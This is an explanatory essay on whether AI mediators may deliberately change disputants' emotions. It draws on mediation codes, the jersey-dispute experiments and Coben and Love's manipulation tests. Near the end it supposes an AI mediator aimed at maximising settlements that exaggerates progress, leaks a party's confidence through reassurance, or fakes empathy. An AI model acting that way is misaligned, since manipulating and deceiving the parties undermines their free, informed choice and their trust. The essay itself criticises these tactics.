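# When may an AI mediator deliberately change the emotions of the parties?

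## Mediation, emotions and AI mediators

In mediation, a third person, the mediator, helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. Separating couples, companies and neighbours use mediation, and some courts now require people to attempt it before a trial. An AI mediator is an AI system that does some or all of a mediator's work. Most AI mediators that researchers have tried are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

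Part of a mediator's job is dealing with the parties' emotions, because people who are furious with each other often refuse terms that would suit them both. In a 2026 experiment, an AI mediator reduced the negative emotion that disputants expressed, while novice human mediators did not. Human mediators disagree about whether they should try to do this, because they have different views of what mediation is for.

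### What a mediator does

The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a 2018 treaty on enforcing settlements across borders, deliberately defines mediation broadly. In the lecture *The Singapore Convention on Mediation*, Morris-Sharma (2025), who chaired the treaty negotiations, identifies two elements of the definition: a third person assists the parties, and that person has no authority to impose a solution. Mediation therefore differs from arbitration, where the third person hears the case and decides it, and from ordinary bargaining, which involves no third person. The treaty does not cover settlements that the parties negotiated alone.

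Mediators' codes of conduct build on the same idea. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, call it self-determination, meaning that each party makes a free, informed and uncoerced choice about both the process and the outcome. Prince points out in *AI and online mediation reshape civil justice* that English judges may now order parties to try to settle, which somewhat limits their choice about the process. Even under such an order, the parties remain free to refuse a settlement.

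A mediator may meet the parties together or separately. A meeting with one party alone is called a private session or caucus, and online it takes place in a break-out room. People admit things there that they would not tell the other side, such as the lowest offer they would take. Under the Model Standards, the mediator may not pass on anything from a private session without the consent of the person who disclosed it. Only the mediator hears what both parties say in private, and neither party can see what mood the mediator is encouraging in the other.

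Practitioners usually identify with one of three styles, which Zumeta describes in *Styles of Mediation*. A facilitative mediator runs the process and leaves the outcome to the parties. The mediator asks questions, looks for the interests behind each side's stated position and gives no opinion on how the case should end. An evaluative mediator works more like a judge at a settlement conference, pointing out weaknesses in each side's case, predicting what a court would do and sometimes recommending terms. Much of this happens with the parties in separate rooms and the mediator moving between them.

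Transformative mediation has a different goal. Its founders, Bush and Folger (2010), argue in *Transformative Mediation* that what people mind most about conflict is that it leaves them feeling weak and self-absorbed. The mediator's task is therefore to support empowerment, a change from weakness towards strength, and recognition, a change from self-absorption towards understanding the other person. Bush and Folger expect that settlement will usually follow, but it is not the aim. They also insist that only the parties can make these changes. In their view, a mediator who tries to get a party to calm down or open up has taken control away from that party.

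Writers on mediation disagree about how separate the styles are. Zumeta reports that most mediators mix techniques and that several writers see a continuum from less to more intervention. Bush and Folger accept that other approaches may be valid but argue that a mediator can coherently practise only one at a time.

### The jersey dispute

Much of the research on AI mediators uses a single invented dispute between a buyer and a seller. Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) wrote it for *KODIS* with an expert in dispute resolution, who helped design it to provoke strong emotions and entrenched positions. They then had 4,061 paid participants from more than 75 countries argue it by text chat, each taking one side.

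The buyer has a terminally ill nephew who is a big fan of the basketball player Kobe Bryant. The buyer orders a $75 replica of the jersey from Bryant's last championship, but it arrives with the name of a player the buyer has never heard of. The seller answers that the website offered a Los Angeles Lakers jersey, not any particular player's, and that all sales are final. When the buyer checks again, Bryant's name is gone from the site. The buyer posts a review to warn other customers, and the seller posts one calling the buyer a "SMARTASS, SLANDERER and a FRAUD".

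The seller reads a different account, which does not mention a nephew. In it, the website clearly stated that the jersey was not for a specific player, the customer complained two weeks after the sale, and an earlier seller also had trouble with this customer. The seller suspects the customer is trying to extort a lower price, and now faces a public review that reads "LIAR AND A CROOK".

The two accounts cannot both be true, and nothing in the scenario shows which one is. The mediator therefore does not know whether the buyer is angry about a real fraud or a listing the buyer misread.

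The parties negotiate four issues: the refund (none, partial or full), the buyer's review, the seller's review, and who apologises. Before the talks, each participant divides 100 points among these issues according to how much each one matters to them, and later earns a bonus based on the points the final deal secures. Researchers can use the points to measure joint gains, the value both parties obtain when each gives up what it cares about less for what it cares about more. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) added a mediator to the scenario and had an AI play the buyer. They gave the buyer 57 points for the refund, 16 for removing the seller's review, 14 for keeping its own and 13 for an apology. The human sellers put on average about 39 points on avoiding a refund, 30 on removing the buyer's review, 16 on keeping their own and 15 on an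 apology. With these points, if the seller pays a partial refund, both sides withdraw their reviews and each apologises, the buyer earns about 58 points and the seller about 65. If either walks away (an impasse), both score nothing.

Participants lose no points by apologizing under these rules, but they refuse to do it anyway, and some forfeit real money by walking out. Hale, Rakshit and colleagues attribute this to the difference between a dispute and a deal. People making a deal expect to gain something and can go elsewhere if the talks fail, and in that setting a show of anger often wins concessions. People in a dispute are focused on a past wrong, and they tend to answer anger with anger.

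In this quarrel, a facilitative mediator might ask the seller what the bad review is costing the shop. An evaluative mediator might ask whether anyone saved a copy of the web page, and tell the seller how a small-claims judge would probably interpret it. A transformative mediator would let the two argue, stepping in mainly to help each say clearly what he or she wants and to point out when one has heard the other.

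### Emotions and the means of changing them

An emotion, in the sense that matters for mediation, is a feeling based on a judgement of a situation. The seller is angry because they believe the buyer is running a scam. If they stop believing this, the anger no longer has a basis, though it may take a while to fade.

Not every theorist accepts this view. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three prominent approaches, which treat emotions mainly as feelings, motivations or evaluations, and mentions hybrids of them. In *Insights and Blindspots of the Cognitivist Theory of Emotions*, Scarantino argues against identifying emotions with judgements, because the brain's fear system can respond to things a person is not aware of having seen. This objection matters for mediation because, if some feelings arise without any judgement, a mediator can also change a party's feelings without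 giving that party anything to judge.

Psychologists who study decisions classify emotions by their source. In *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, Vastfjall, Slovic and colleagues (2016) call a feeling integral when it is part of how a person sees the option under consideration, and incidental when it is unrelated to the decision, like a passing mood. The buyer's anger at the seller is integral. Irritation left over from a bad morning at work is incidental, and so is the calm that a pleasant room or soft music brings. Real cases can be harder to classify. The buyer's grief for the nephew is unrelated to anything the seller did, but it is why a $75 jersey matters so much.

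Deliberately raising, lowering or redirecting what another person feels is emotion induction. A mediator has at least seven means of doing it, and each is easy to picture in the jersey dispute:

- Choice of words. The mediator refers to "the disagreement about the listing" where the buyer had said "fraud".
- New information. The mediator tells the seller about the nephew. If the buyer mentioned him only in a private session, the mediator needs the buyer's permission first.
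- Reappraisal, which means changing a feeling by changing how the person understands the situation. The mediator suggests to the buyer that the seller may have worded the page badly and corrected it later, with no intent to cheat.
- Validation, or telling a person that their feelings or views are understandable or legitimate. "Anyone would be upset to find that review under their name" takes no side on who misread what.
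- Timing. The mediator calls a break after an insult, or holds back an offer until the other side is ready to hear it.
- The mediator's own displayed emotion. A steady, warm manner tends to spread, and so does visible impatience. An AI mediator working in text can display emotion only through its wording, and whether it feels anything is a separate matter.
- The setting. For people who meet in person this covers the seating, the lighting and whether there is anything to eat. In the online jersey dispute it includes a chat window that makes each party wait for the other's reply before writing again.

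These means differ in how much a party can assess. The seller can ask whether the story about the nephew is true and whether it bears on a refund. A party can also reject a reappraisal as naive. Music and lighting contain no claims to check, and a soothing tone contains hardly any. Validation is harder to classify, since "your anger is understandable" may be a sincere opinion or a stock phrase the mediator uses on everyone.

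### Four jobs for an AI mediator

In a framework published in MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table*, Jared Curhan of MIT and Jonathan Gratch place AI in front of a party as its bargaining agent, beside the party as a coach, behind it as support for the team, or between the parties as a mediator. An AI mediator can do at least four different jobs.

An AI mediator can monitor a chat and step in when needed. In Hale and Gratch's system, a small, fast model reads each new message and rates from one to ten how much the moment calls for a mediator. If the score is above seven, a larger model writes to the parties. The instructions list five reasons for intervening: personal attacks, deadlock, misunderstanding, demands the other side cannot meet, and a request from one of the parties. The model is also given the number of points each side has put on each issue. In a dispute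 over a jersey, one of the system's messages proposed two possible settlements. Either the buyer would post a brief apology while the seller took down or updated the review and gave a 20% store credit, or the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund and both would post neutral updates. A human mediator in the same study told the parties only that both would "have to make some compromises". Hale and Gratch think LLMs may naturally lean towards evaluative mediation, but they use the term loosely, for any mediator who proposes solutions, and nobody in the jersey dispute was predicting what a court would do.

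A second job is rewriting messages. The buyer types "You are a thief" and the system proposes "I feel cheated, because the site said Bryant when I ordered" before the seller reads anything. The AI may never address either party in its own name. Much depends on whether the buyer approves the new wording and whether the seller knows the buyer had help.

An AI mediator can also prepare one party in a private session, as human mediators do. Before the talks begin, it might help the buyer work out whether the refund or the apology matters more. This resembles coaching, which can work. The Program on Negotiation, a consortium of Harvard, MIT and Tufts, lists an experiment in which an AI coach that pointed out people's negotiating mistakes improved their performance in practice negotiations, compared with a system that gave no feedback. But a coach owes loyalty to one side, while a mediator who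 prepares the buyer will also deal with the seller and has to be fair to both.

The last job, drafting a joint statement, mostly arises in groups. The system collects people's written views on a question and drafts a text that as many of them as possible can accept. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Tessler and colleagues on divisive topics, in which groups with an AI mediator found common ground more often than groups with a human one. In the jersey dispute, the equivalent would be a short notice that both sides post in place of their reviews.

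### Where such systems are in use

The main practical argument for AI mediators is that human mediators are specialised, expensive and hard to find. Jason Ward makes this argument for Canadian family law in *Le bien-fondé de la médiation judiciaire assistée par IA* (CBA National Magazine, 2026). Canada's civil courts heard more than 278,500 family cases in a year, and by some counts up to 80% of the parties had no lawyer.

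Software already helps many people settle disputes. According to Ward, the Australian service amica has helped more than 17,000 separating couples agree on property and some parenting questions since 2020, and the company ODR.com sells family courts in Canada and the United States a platform that builds on the Australian work. Ward adds that no jurisdiction has yet built a complete system of the kind he wants courts to host. Prince's older examples include eBay, which resolves millions of disputes a year through a system that began with ideas from mediation and became steadily more automated, and British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which guides people with small claims through a decision tree. Prince credits tools like these with structuring negotiations and suggesting outcomes, but not with calming the parties.

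Human mediators have begun to use AI themselves, to summarise documents or to test whether a party's expectations are realistic. UMass Amherst (2026) announced in April that its National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution and an international partner body had issued guidance on using AI to mediators, judges and lawyers.

The work on emotions is at an earlier stage. Systems that try to calm a live quarrel belong to affective computing, the design of systems that detect, express or influence human emotion. As of late 2026, the evidence about such interventions comes from experiments. In the jersey studies, the participants were anonymous, played a role and had a few dollars at stake.

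### Three views

Suppose an AI mediator in the jersey dispute could reduce the seller's anger before the buyer makes the next offer. On the managing view, calming the seller is part of the mediator's job, and it may do so deliberately as long as this helps the parties reach a good agreement of their own. On the open-influence view, the mediator may try to change the seller's feelings only by means the seller can see and is free to refuse. On the hands-off view, the mediator should help both parties speak and decide however angry they are, and leave any change in their feelings to them.

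## The case for managing the parties' emotions

Supporters of managing emotions think a mediator who ignores emotion fails the parties. They argue that angry people provoke each other and harden their positions, so they stop looking for trades that both would want. Both then leave with less than they could have had, often with nothing. Gehris (2005) says ignoring emotion is a mistake because parties who avoid it never reach the real issues.

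### From anger to lost gains

The account of escalation behind this argument comes largely from the psychologist Dean Pruitt. In *Social Conflict*, Pruitt (2007) uses "escalation" to mean that a party becomes increasingly contentious over time. Sometimes only one side escalates, as when the chair of a rambling meeting suggests returning to the topic, then demands it, then pounds the table. More often both sides escalate in what Pruitt calls a conflict spiral, where each harsh move provokes a harsher reply.

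The parties' aims change as a conflict escalates. *Social Conflict*, a University of Oregon course outline, lists the usual progression: tactics get heavier, the issues multiply, and each side goes from wanting to do well, to wanting to win, to wanting to hurt the other. A seller who wants to do well can accept a deal that also pleases the buyer, but a seller who wants to hurt the buyer will see the buyer's satisfaction as a reason to refuse.

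*Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) includes a dispute over a jersey. The seller first offers $50 for the returned jersey if both reviews are withdrawn and the buyer apologises. The buyer agrees about the reviews but wants the full $75 and refuses to apologise, so they are $25 and an apology apart. Then the buyer mentions a screenshot of the listing, and the seller calls this a lie and threatens to change the bad review. The buyer threatens to post the screenshot, the seller threatens to report the buyer for fraud, the buyer brings up the Attorney General, and the seller walks out.

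The buyer and seller each got zero points, and either side's terms would have been better for both. With the buyer's weights and the average seller's weights from Hale and Gratch's experiment, the seller's opening terms would have earned the buyer about 45 points and the seller about 65. The buyer's terms would have earned the buyer about 73 and the seller about 30.

Anger can also do damage when neither party walks out. To find a trade, the parties have to tell each other what they care about most, and Hale and Gratch argue that heated disputes make this less likely. A seller who worries more about the review than the money could help solve the problem by saying so, but a seller who believes the buyer is an extortionist would expect the buyer to exploit that information. So the seller insists on everything, and the buyer never learns that taking down the review might get them a refund.

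There is some evidence for each step. Rakshit and colleagues analysed 2,025 jersey disputes, of which 19% ended without agreement. The rate was 33% among the most frustrated quarter and 6% among the least frustrated. But participants rated frustration afterwards, so a failed negotiation may have affected how they remembered it. *The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution* (Friedman, Anderson and colleagues, 2004) used data from online mediation and found that expressing anger lowered the chance of a settlement, partly because it provoked an angry reply. Hale and Gratch rely on older laboratory studies of bargaining for the last step, from bad feeling to smaller joint gains.

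Waiting for the parties to calm down may let the conflict get worse. *The Persistence of Structural Change* (2015), a Carnegie Mellon University teaching table on how conflicts last, accepts that emotions usually fade quickly, but warns that they can first harden into hostile attitudes and goals, which then cause new anger. If this is right, the mediator has a short time in which a few words may still help. The same reasoning also supports a step as modest as a ten-minute break.

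Hale and Gratch describe an exchange that shows what can happen when a mediator deals only with the terms of a settlement. A human mediator asks the seller to consider a refund if the buyer returns the jersey. The seller agrees at once, but complains that the buyer never got in touch before posting a dishonest review. Nobody responds to the complaint. The buyer, played by an AI, accepts the return, insists that the seller's review come down and refuses to apologise without an admission of fault. "I don't negotiate with customers like this," the seller writes, and the talks collapse, even though the parties had already agreed on the refund, the issue to which sellers on average gave the most points. A single exchange can't prove that a sentence acknowledging the seller's complaint would have saved the deal, but it is the kind of failure that supporters of managing emotions would expect.

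### What mediators do with emotion

According to Hale and Gratch, Douglas and Coburn surveyed professional mediators and found that most encourage the free expression of emotion. In the jersey dispute, such a mediator might say to the buyer, "Before we discuss the refund, tell the seller what it was like to open that parcel."

Defenders of letting the parties voice their emotions argue that people who have had their say find the process fairer and feel understood, even if voicing emotions may seem likely to make the quarrel worse. *A Matter of Feelings* (Kalter, Bollen and colleagues, 2021) cites several earlier studies in support. Some trainers also claim that an emotion dissipates once someone recognises it, and the slides in edX's *Dig deeper* therefore teach mediators to say "I see that you are angry" and ask why.

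Letting parties express their emotions can also go wrong. A mediator writing in Wolters Kluwer's *Mediation as a Megaphone* recalls encouraging parties to talk through their issues together without anticipating how strong their emotions would be. This led to emotional flooding, which is when people are too overwhelmed to think. Plaintiff Magazine's *Emotions in mediation* therefore advises mediators to let people vent a little at a time and to steer them towards sentences that begin with "I", such as the buyer's "I felt cheated".

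A mediator can also learn from a party's anger. Picard and Siltanen, whom Hale and Gratch quote, call emotion "the pathway to discovering the values that are threatened" in a conflict. A mediator who follows this idea responds to the seller's outburst by asking, "What would it mean for you if that review stayed up?" The seller might answer that the shop depends on its reputation for honesty. The mediator now knows that a public correction may matter more to the seller than $75, which nobody could have learned from "all sales are final".

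Mediators often have to put the parties' feelings into words themselves. In *Naming emotions in dispute mediators' strategic maneuvering*, Greco, Cigada and Jermini-Martinez Soria (2024) studied seven role-played sessions in French. They found that mediators named the bad feelings at the root of the conflict and also described to the parties how their feelings had improved during the session. A mediator might tell a seller early on, "It sounds as if you feel humiliated," and tell both parties near the end, "An hour ago you were both furious, and now you are working out who pays the postage." Greco and colleagues think naming a feeling clarifies what the conflict is about and lets the parties argue about the feeling as they would about any other claim.

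Jermini-Martinez Soria (2024), in *What Place for Parties' Emotions in Dispute Mediation's Discourse?*, adds three Italian sessions to these and quotes certified mediators. In a dispute over a large loan, a man says that he should not have done what he did and that it can't be repaired. The mediator asks, "Do you regret what happened between you?" The mediator inferred regret, a word the man had not used, but asked him about it so that he could say no.

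In *Facilitating Conflict Transformation*, Jameson, Bodtker and Linker (2010) give the most practical list of strategies for bringing emotion into the conversation. They watched eight simulated mediations of a workplace conflict and identified five, each of which could be used in the jersey dispute.

| Strategy | What the mediator might say |
|---|---|
| Grant legitimacy | To the seller: "Most shop owners would be upset to read that they are a crook." |
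| Encourage the person to identify the emotion | To the buyer: "Is it mainly anger, or are you also disappointed for your nephew?" |
| Confront avoidance | To the buyer: "You say it's only about the money, but you keep coming back to the review." |
| Paraphrase the emotion | To the seller: "You feel insulted that the customer went public before writing to you." |
| Encourage emotional perspective-taking | To the seller: "Imagine opening that parcel when you were expecting Bryant's name. How would you feel?" |

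Granting legitimacy is a form of validation, and some people worry that it can sound like taking sides. CEDR's *Emotion in mediation* gives the usual answer, that acknowledging someone's concerns is not the same as agreeing with them.

While these techniques draw feelings out, others aim more directly at changing them. According to Kalter and colleagues, the mediation researcher Tricia Jones expects a mediator to recognise what a party feels, help the party understand it, and help the party reappraise the situation. Jones and Andrea Bodtker warned in 2001 that the demands of strong emotion can make people perform worse, which is a reason to attempt the reappraisal before the bargaining starts. The mediator might ask the seller, "Could this be a disappointed fan who misread the page, and not a scammer?" *How the Inside Out of Emotions Affects the Inside of a Mediation* (Holtz, 2016) recommends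 reminding people with a shared history that they once liked or respected each other. This would be of little use between strangers arguing over a jersey.

These skills depend on reading people correctly, and human mediators are uneven at it. Kalter and colleagues surveyed Dutch mediators and their clients after disputes between supervisors and subordinates. The mediators' ratings of supervisors' anger, fear and sadness had a correlation of 0.59 with the supervisors' own reports (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). For subordinates the correlation was 0.09, although they had stronger negative feelings. Kalter and colleagues point out that subordinates tend to hide what they feel. A mediator who acts on visible emotion may therefore give more help to the party who is freer to show it.

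### Why no mediator is emotionally neutral

Defenders of managing the parties' emotions argue that no mediator keeps out of them, though some people might prefer one who did. Douglas and Field report in *Therapeutic Jurisprudence* that key theorists regard the mediator's neutrality as a myth that hides how much the mediator affects both the process and what the parties discuss. Courts and governments still rely on the idea of neutrality to justify mediation.

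A mediator's silence about feelings also affects the parties. In one of Jermini-Martinez Soria's role-plays, a woman explains that she no longer feels comfortable in her flat because of a conflict with her roommate, and that she does not think she has to keep paying rent. The mediator asks about the rent. This may have been sensible, but it was still a choice not to address her feelings, and she may have concluded that they were irrelevant. In the jersey dispute, a mediator who does not comment on the word "crook" leaves the seller to guess whether the mediator agrees with it.

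Small arrangements before the talks can also matter. *Emotions in ODR* (Poblet and Casanovas, 2007), a review of research on online dispute resolution, describes a simulation by Nadler in which pairs who chatted briefly by telephone before negotiating by e-mail were more than four times as likely to reach agreement as pairs who had not. Whoever designs a mediation has to decide whether to include such a chat, and either choice affects the parties' emotions.

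The argument works against the view that a mediator can avoid influencing emotions, but it does much less to justify any particular influence. A mediator has to use some tone of voice but does not have to flatter the seller into paying. Those who favor managing emotions still need a reason to prefer deliberate influence to accidental influence, and the reason they give is the harm that escalation does.

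### Why give the job to an AI system

The buyer and seller in a dispute over a $75 jersey are unlikely to hire a mediator, because an hour of a professional's time could cost more than the jersey. For disputes this small, the realistic alternative to an AI mediator is usually no mediator. There are many such disputes. Poblet and Casanovas reported that a single online provider, SquareTrade, had handled more than one and a half million disputes by 2007. If unmanaged anger makes people lose deals they would have wanted, the scarcity of human mediators means that most of them get no help in preventing it.

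Human mediators also suffer from the work. Gehris includes "scapegoat" among their roles, and Seu, who writes on the psychology of mediation, urges them to consider its "toxic impact" on their own well-being. In Wolters Kluwer's *Mediating From the Neck Up*, a mediator proposes a grid on which mediators plot their own emotions next to their clients', as a first step towards controlling them. This control is already easier in text. Poblet and Casanovas cite Raines's observation that online mediators have time to compose a reply to an inflammatory message and do not need a poker face. Using an AI mediator reduces the problem further, because it does not tire during a long session or become curt with a party who has insulted it.

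However, a patient system can still lack skill, and one that misreads quiet people will misread them in every dispute it handles. The argument from scarcity also supports any cheap mediation, including mediation that deals only with the refund and the reviews. To justify working on the parties' feelings, its defenders must add the argument from escalation. Hale and Gratch's experiment at least suggests that an AI mediator can do this work.

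### More settlements or better ones

Critics suspect that managing emotions mainly serves the court or company running the mediation scheme. A calmer seller signs more readily, and the scheme's operator records a success whether or not the seller should have signed. Friedman and colleagues give this suspicion some support. They found one situation in which the complaining party's anger did not hinder settlement: when the other party was especially vulnerable. A seller who cannot survive another bad review may settle with a furious buyer because there is no choice, and that settlement would count toward the settlement rate like any other.

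Defenders reply that the aim is a better agreement, and that managing emotions improves its terms. A mediator can learn from the parties' emotions what each side values, and calmer parties can use that information to make trades. In Jameson and colleagues' simulations, the most comprehensive agreements came when mediators combined the five strategies. Picard and Siltanen make a stronger claim, that the values revealed by emotion are the key to lasting change. Defenders can add that anger pushes people into bad decisions, so a seller who walks out in a rage has not made a freer choice than one who has cooled down.

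The weak point in this reply is its claim that the calmer mood led to the better deal. Hale and Gratch say they have not shown that regulating emotion creates joint gains. Their AI mediator also suggested trade-offs far more often than the human mediators did, and those suggestions could have improved the deals even if everyone had stayed angry. It did not significantly reduce walkouts, so the experiment did not clearly produce even the extra settlements that critics worry about. Eight simulated mediations are too few to separate the effect of the five strategies from the skill of the mediators who combined them. Role-played disputes also provide little evidence of lasting change, because the participants do not have to live with the agreement afterwards.

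## The case for open influence only

A mediator can accept that anger ruins deals and still object to some ways of reducing it. Suppose the seller in the jersey dispute agrees to a refund and learns a week later that the mediator faked sympathy to win their agreement. Even if the terms are good, the seller will probably feel cheated. On the open-influence view, a mediator may influence a party's feelings if this helps the party decide and the party would not consider it a trick if they found out.

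The fullest statement of this view is *Trick or Treat*, a short magazine article for working mediators by two American law professors, Coben and Love (2010). They consider imagined examples, such as a mediator who serves hot drinks and another who hides messages in a slide show, and judge which are acceptable. They ran no experiments, so their conclusions depend entirely on their arguments.

### Two senses of "manipulate"

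Coben and Love take two meanings of "manipulate" from the dictionary: handling something with skill, and managing people by a clever and often unfair contrivance. Philosophers have more exact definitions and disagree about them, but this distinction is enough to sort most of the examples.

Every competent mediator manipulates in the sense of handling things skilfully. Someone has to choose the room, explain the process, set an agenda and get the talks moving again when they stall, and Coben and Love would criticise a mediator who didn't. These choices have a large effect on the bargaining, and the mediator often makes them alone. Coben and Love object only to contrivance, and they ask two questions to detect it:

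- The self-determination question: does the move help a party understand what is at stake for them, what the other side is saying, what options they have, and how a proposal relates to their own interests?
- The integrity question: is the move consistent with the integrity of the mediator and the process, meaning that it is not tricky or devious?

The answer to the integrity question is no if the mediator lies or puts one side at a disadvantage. Coben and Love also grow more suspicious of a move the more the mediator hides. If the answer to both questions is yes, they consider the move more likely to be sound, but not guaranteed to be.

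A mediator needs to ask both whether a move is honest and whether it helps the parties decide well, because a move can do one without the other. A mediator who invents a statistic about small-claims cases might get a stubborn seller to read the buyer's offer properly, but that is still lying. A mediator who announces that nobody eats until everyone signs is being open, but hungry people who want to go home do not decide well.

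### From warm drinks to false congratulations

One of the imagined mediators serves coffee and tea after reading that warm drinks inspire warm thoughts. Another warms cookies in the room so that the smell will make people friendlier. Coben and Love accept both because the parties can see what is on the table, it probably makes them feel better, and it gives neither side an inside advantage. But they think secretly injecting the smell into the room leans towards devious manipulation. The smell may have the same effect either way, but a party who sees the cookies can at least suspect that someone wants them in a good mood.

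Coben and Love treat pictures in a similar way. They accept family photographs and calm seascapes, because these at most make people more open and do not push them towards a deal. They object to a slide show that flashes a half-second message urging generosity every 30 seconds, whether or not the message works. A mediator can therefore fail the integrity question without changing anyone's feelings.

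Food and breaks can be necessary, since tired people stop following the discussion. Delaying lunch to wear the parties down is wrong. But some parties want to use their own hunger as a deadline for a final push, and Coben and Love think this is probably acceptable if the mediator is open about it and the parties agree. In a column a decade earlier, Coben described being stunned by how many mediators at a Minnesota bar event approved of strongly encouraging parties to skip lunch. The column appears in EDNY ADR Department and Columbia Law School's *Mediation Manipulation* (2019), a set of readings for an ethics seminar at the school.

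A mediator's choice of words raises fewer objections. A mediator may call a fight over custody "parenting arrangements", provided both sides get the same treatment. Coben and Love also approve of a reminder that the mediator Margaret Shaw gave in a commercial case. During a break, the plaintiff had mentioned having trouble paying his mortgage. When the talks were close to collapse, Shaw reminded him that the money on offer would pay it off. This presumably changed how he felt about the offer, but it gave him a reason that he could check.

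Silence is harder to judge. Many people find it uncomfortable and will say something to end it, which can produce new ideas. One of the imagined mediators notices that the stubborn party is especially uncomfortable with silence and prolongs it for that reason. Coben and Love say this can become devious, because people blurt out things they regret a moment later. The stubborn party also learns nothing from the discomfort about whether the other side's offer is any good.

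They distinguish real empathy from strategic empathy. A party who feels that the mediator understands them may become stronger and think more clearly. But a mediator who fakes understanding just before asking for a large concession fails the integrity question, and may not get the concession, since people often notice insincerity. The sentence "Most shop owners would be upset to read that" could be either kind, depending on whether the mediator believes it and what the mediator is about to ask for.

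In Coben and Love's last example, which they find particularly bad, the mediator privately congratulates each side on the deal to stop them regretting it, while believing that only one of them did well. A mediator can't be sure why people settle or whether a deal is good for them, so Coben and Love recommend praising the parties' hard work and asking whether the terms meet their needs and can work in practice.

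Lawyers who mediate now face a stricter rule on what they may tell the parties, set out in the American Bar Association's ethics opinion *A Lawyer's Duties to Avoid Misleading Communications* (2025). As Waldman explains in *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* (2026), they should not tell a party that a settlement is in that party's best interest, even if they think so. The opinion's rationale is that people discount what the other side's lawyer tells them but take a neutral person at face value. This supports the open-influence view because it means a mediator's trick does more damage than an opponent's. Waldman, who has always seen the mediator's job as helping both parties end up better off, is uneasy about the rule.

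### When only the novice is affected

Coben and Love count it against a move if it doesn't work on experienced parties. They have in mind repeat players, such as an insurer or a shop with many complaints, who use mediation often. In the jersey dispute, suppose the mediator lets a long silence follow the buyer's demand for $75. The buyer has never been in a mediation, gets nervous and says that $60 would do. The seller has sat through dozens of these silences and waits. The silence cost the buyer $15, even though the mediator treated both parties alike.

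In an earlier column, Coben writes that mediators routinely manipulate and deceive people to get settlements, and that sophisticated clients know and expect this, but unsophisticated ones "are not so lucky". If a tactic works only on people who don't recognise it, using it on everyone favours parties who have been through mediation before.

The objection has limits. A repeat player also knows why the mediator serves coffee, and could take advantage of an opponent's good mood, yet Coben and Love allow the coffee because it seems harmless. A repeat player's immunity to a move matters more when the move pushes someone towards a particular concession. A mediator can reduce the problem by explaining the move to both parties, or by relying on things that would also influence an experienced party, such as a new fact about the listing.

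### What the professional codes leave open

Coben and Love base their question about self-determination on the 2005 Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators. The standards forbid a mediator to undermine a party's free and informed choice because of ego, pressure from a court, or a wish for higher settlement rates or larger fees. But the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, which issued the standards, concede that no mediator can personally ensure that every choice is free and informed. The standards define impartiality as freedom from favouritism, bias or prejudice, and tell mediators to avoid even the appearance of partiality. A mediator may not knowingly misrepresent a material fact, but may provide small items that help the mediation along, such as cookies.

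The Model Standards never mention emotion. A mediator who fakes sympathy has not obviously misrepresented a material fact, and one who uses silence equally on both parties has not obviously shown favouritism. On both points, Coben and Love ask for more than the standards require. The standards have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them, and a joint committee is now reassessing them, according to the American Arbitration Association's May 2026 column *Mediation Standards of Conduct*.

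The International Mediation Institute, a non-profit that certifies mediators worldwide, comes closer to the subject in a revised code. The institute has been preparing the code for several years and was still holding public consultations on the draft in 2026. Its earlier code, from 2008, covers only the mediators it certifies (International Mediation Institute, *7 Keys*, 2020).

The January 2024 draft of the International Mediation Institute's *Revised IMI Code of Conduct for Mediators* defines a voluntary decision as one "not dominated by feelings of distress or helplessness" that come from other people's pressure, including the mediator's. If pressure seems to have put a party in that state, the mediator must explore how the party feels and whether they can still choose. A party who has considered the best and worst alternatives and still wants to go ahead has decided voluntarily. The draft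 also lets a mediator treat the parties differently where one needs support to decide for themselves, but only as far as necessary and with care not to appear biased.

These rules would protect a buyer frightened by the seller's threats into dropping a claim. They have little bearing on a seller who is furious about a bad review, because that anger comes from the dispute and does not leave the seller helpless. The rules forbid pressure that is likely to reduce a party's choice and lies that could undermine it, but they do not specify whether a mediator may try to calm someone or must disclose doing so. The closest provision requires mediators to disclose their preferred style of mediation to the parties at the start.

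Neither text was written for AI mediators. The Model Standards are guidelines for "persons mediating", and the institute's drafters define online mediation as something a human mediator conducts. Anyone who wants to hold an AI mediator to these principles has to work out how they apply.

### Private messages from an AI mediator

Suppose an AI mediator in the jersey dispute chats privately with each party. It tells the buyer that the seller most likely worded the listing badly and corrected it later, and it tells the seller that the buyer most likely misread a clear listing. Each message is a reappraisal that might calm its reader and looks reasonable by itself. But the two explanations conflict, so they can't both be the most likely one. If the buyer and seller compared their chats, they would conclude that the mediator tells people whatever calms them down.

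The mediator can fix this with a small change in wording, saying "the seller may have worded the listing badly" and "the buyer may have misread it." Both statements are true, since the mediator doesn't know what happened. They also help with the self-determination question, because they remind each party of a possibility that anger has made them overlook. The weaker wording may calm people less, and on the open-influence view the mediator has to accept that.

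A good working rule would be for the mediator to write every private message as if the other party might read it. It can't apply this literally, because it has to keep what each party says confidential, but it can describe its methods to both at the start: "In our private chats I may suggest a kinder reading of what the other person did. I will do the same with them." This reveals no confidences, and either party can decline such suggestions.

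A mediator can also reveal a confidence by changing a party's mood. Suppose the buyer admits in private that $40 would be enough. If the AI mediator then tells the seller, "I wouldn't worry too much about the refund," the seller relaxes and holds out for a refund below $75. The confidentiality rule in the Model Standards also covers indirect disclosure, and reassurance based on a secret seems a clear case of it. Coben's earlier column describes a related habit among human mediators, who exaggerate progress early on to keep people going, then warn of a stalemate when a deal is close. An AI mediator instructed to maximise settlements could adopt the same tactic, and would fail the integrity question for the same reason.

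Real and strategic empathy are harder to tell apart in a machine. If genuine empathy requires feeling something, an AI mediator may have none to offer, and every "I'm so sorry to hear that" would count as false. It is more workable to judge each sentence by what it claims. The mediator could then avoid "I feel for you" and still validate a party with statements whose truth doesn't depend on its own feelings, such as "Many people would be hurt by that review." Timing would still be a problem, because a party who read the whole chat would see the validation as a technique if it came only before requests for concessions.

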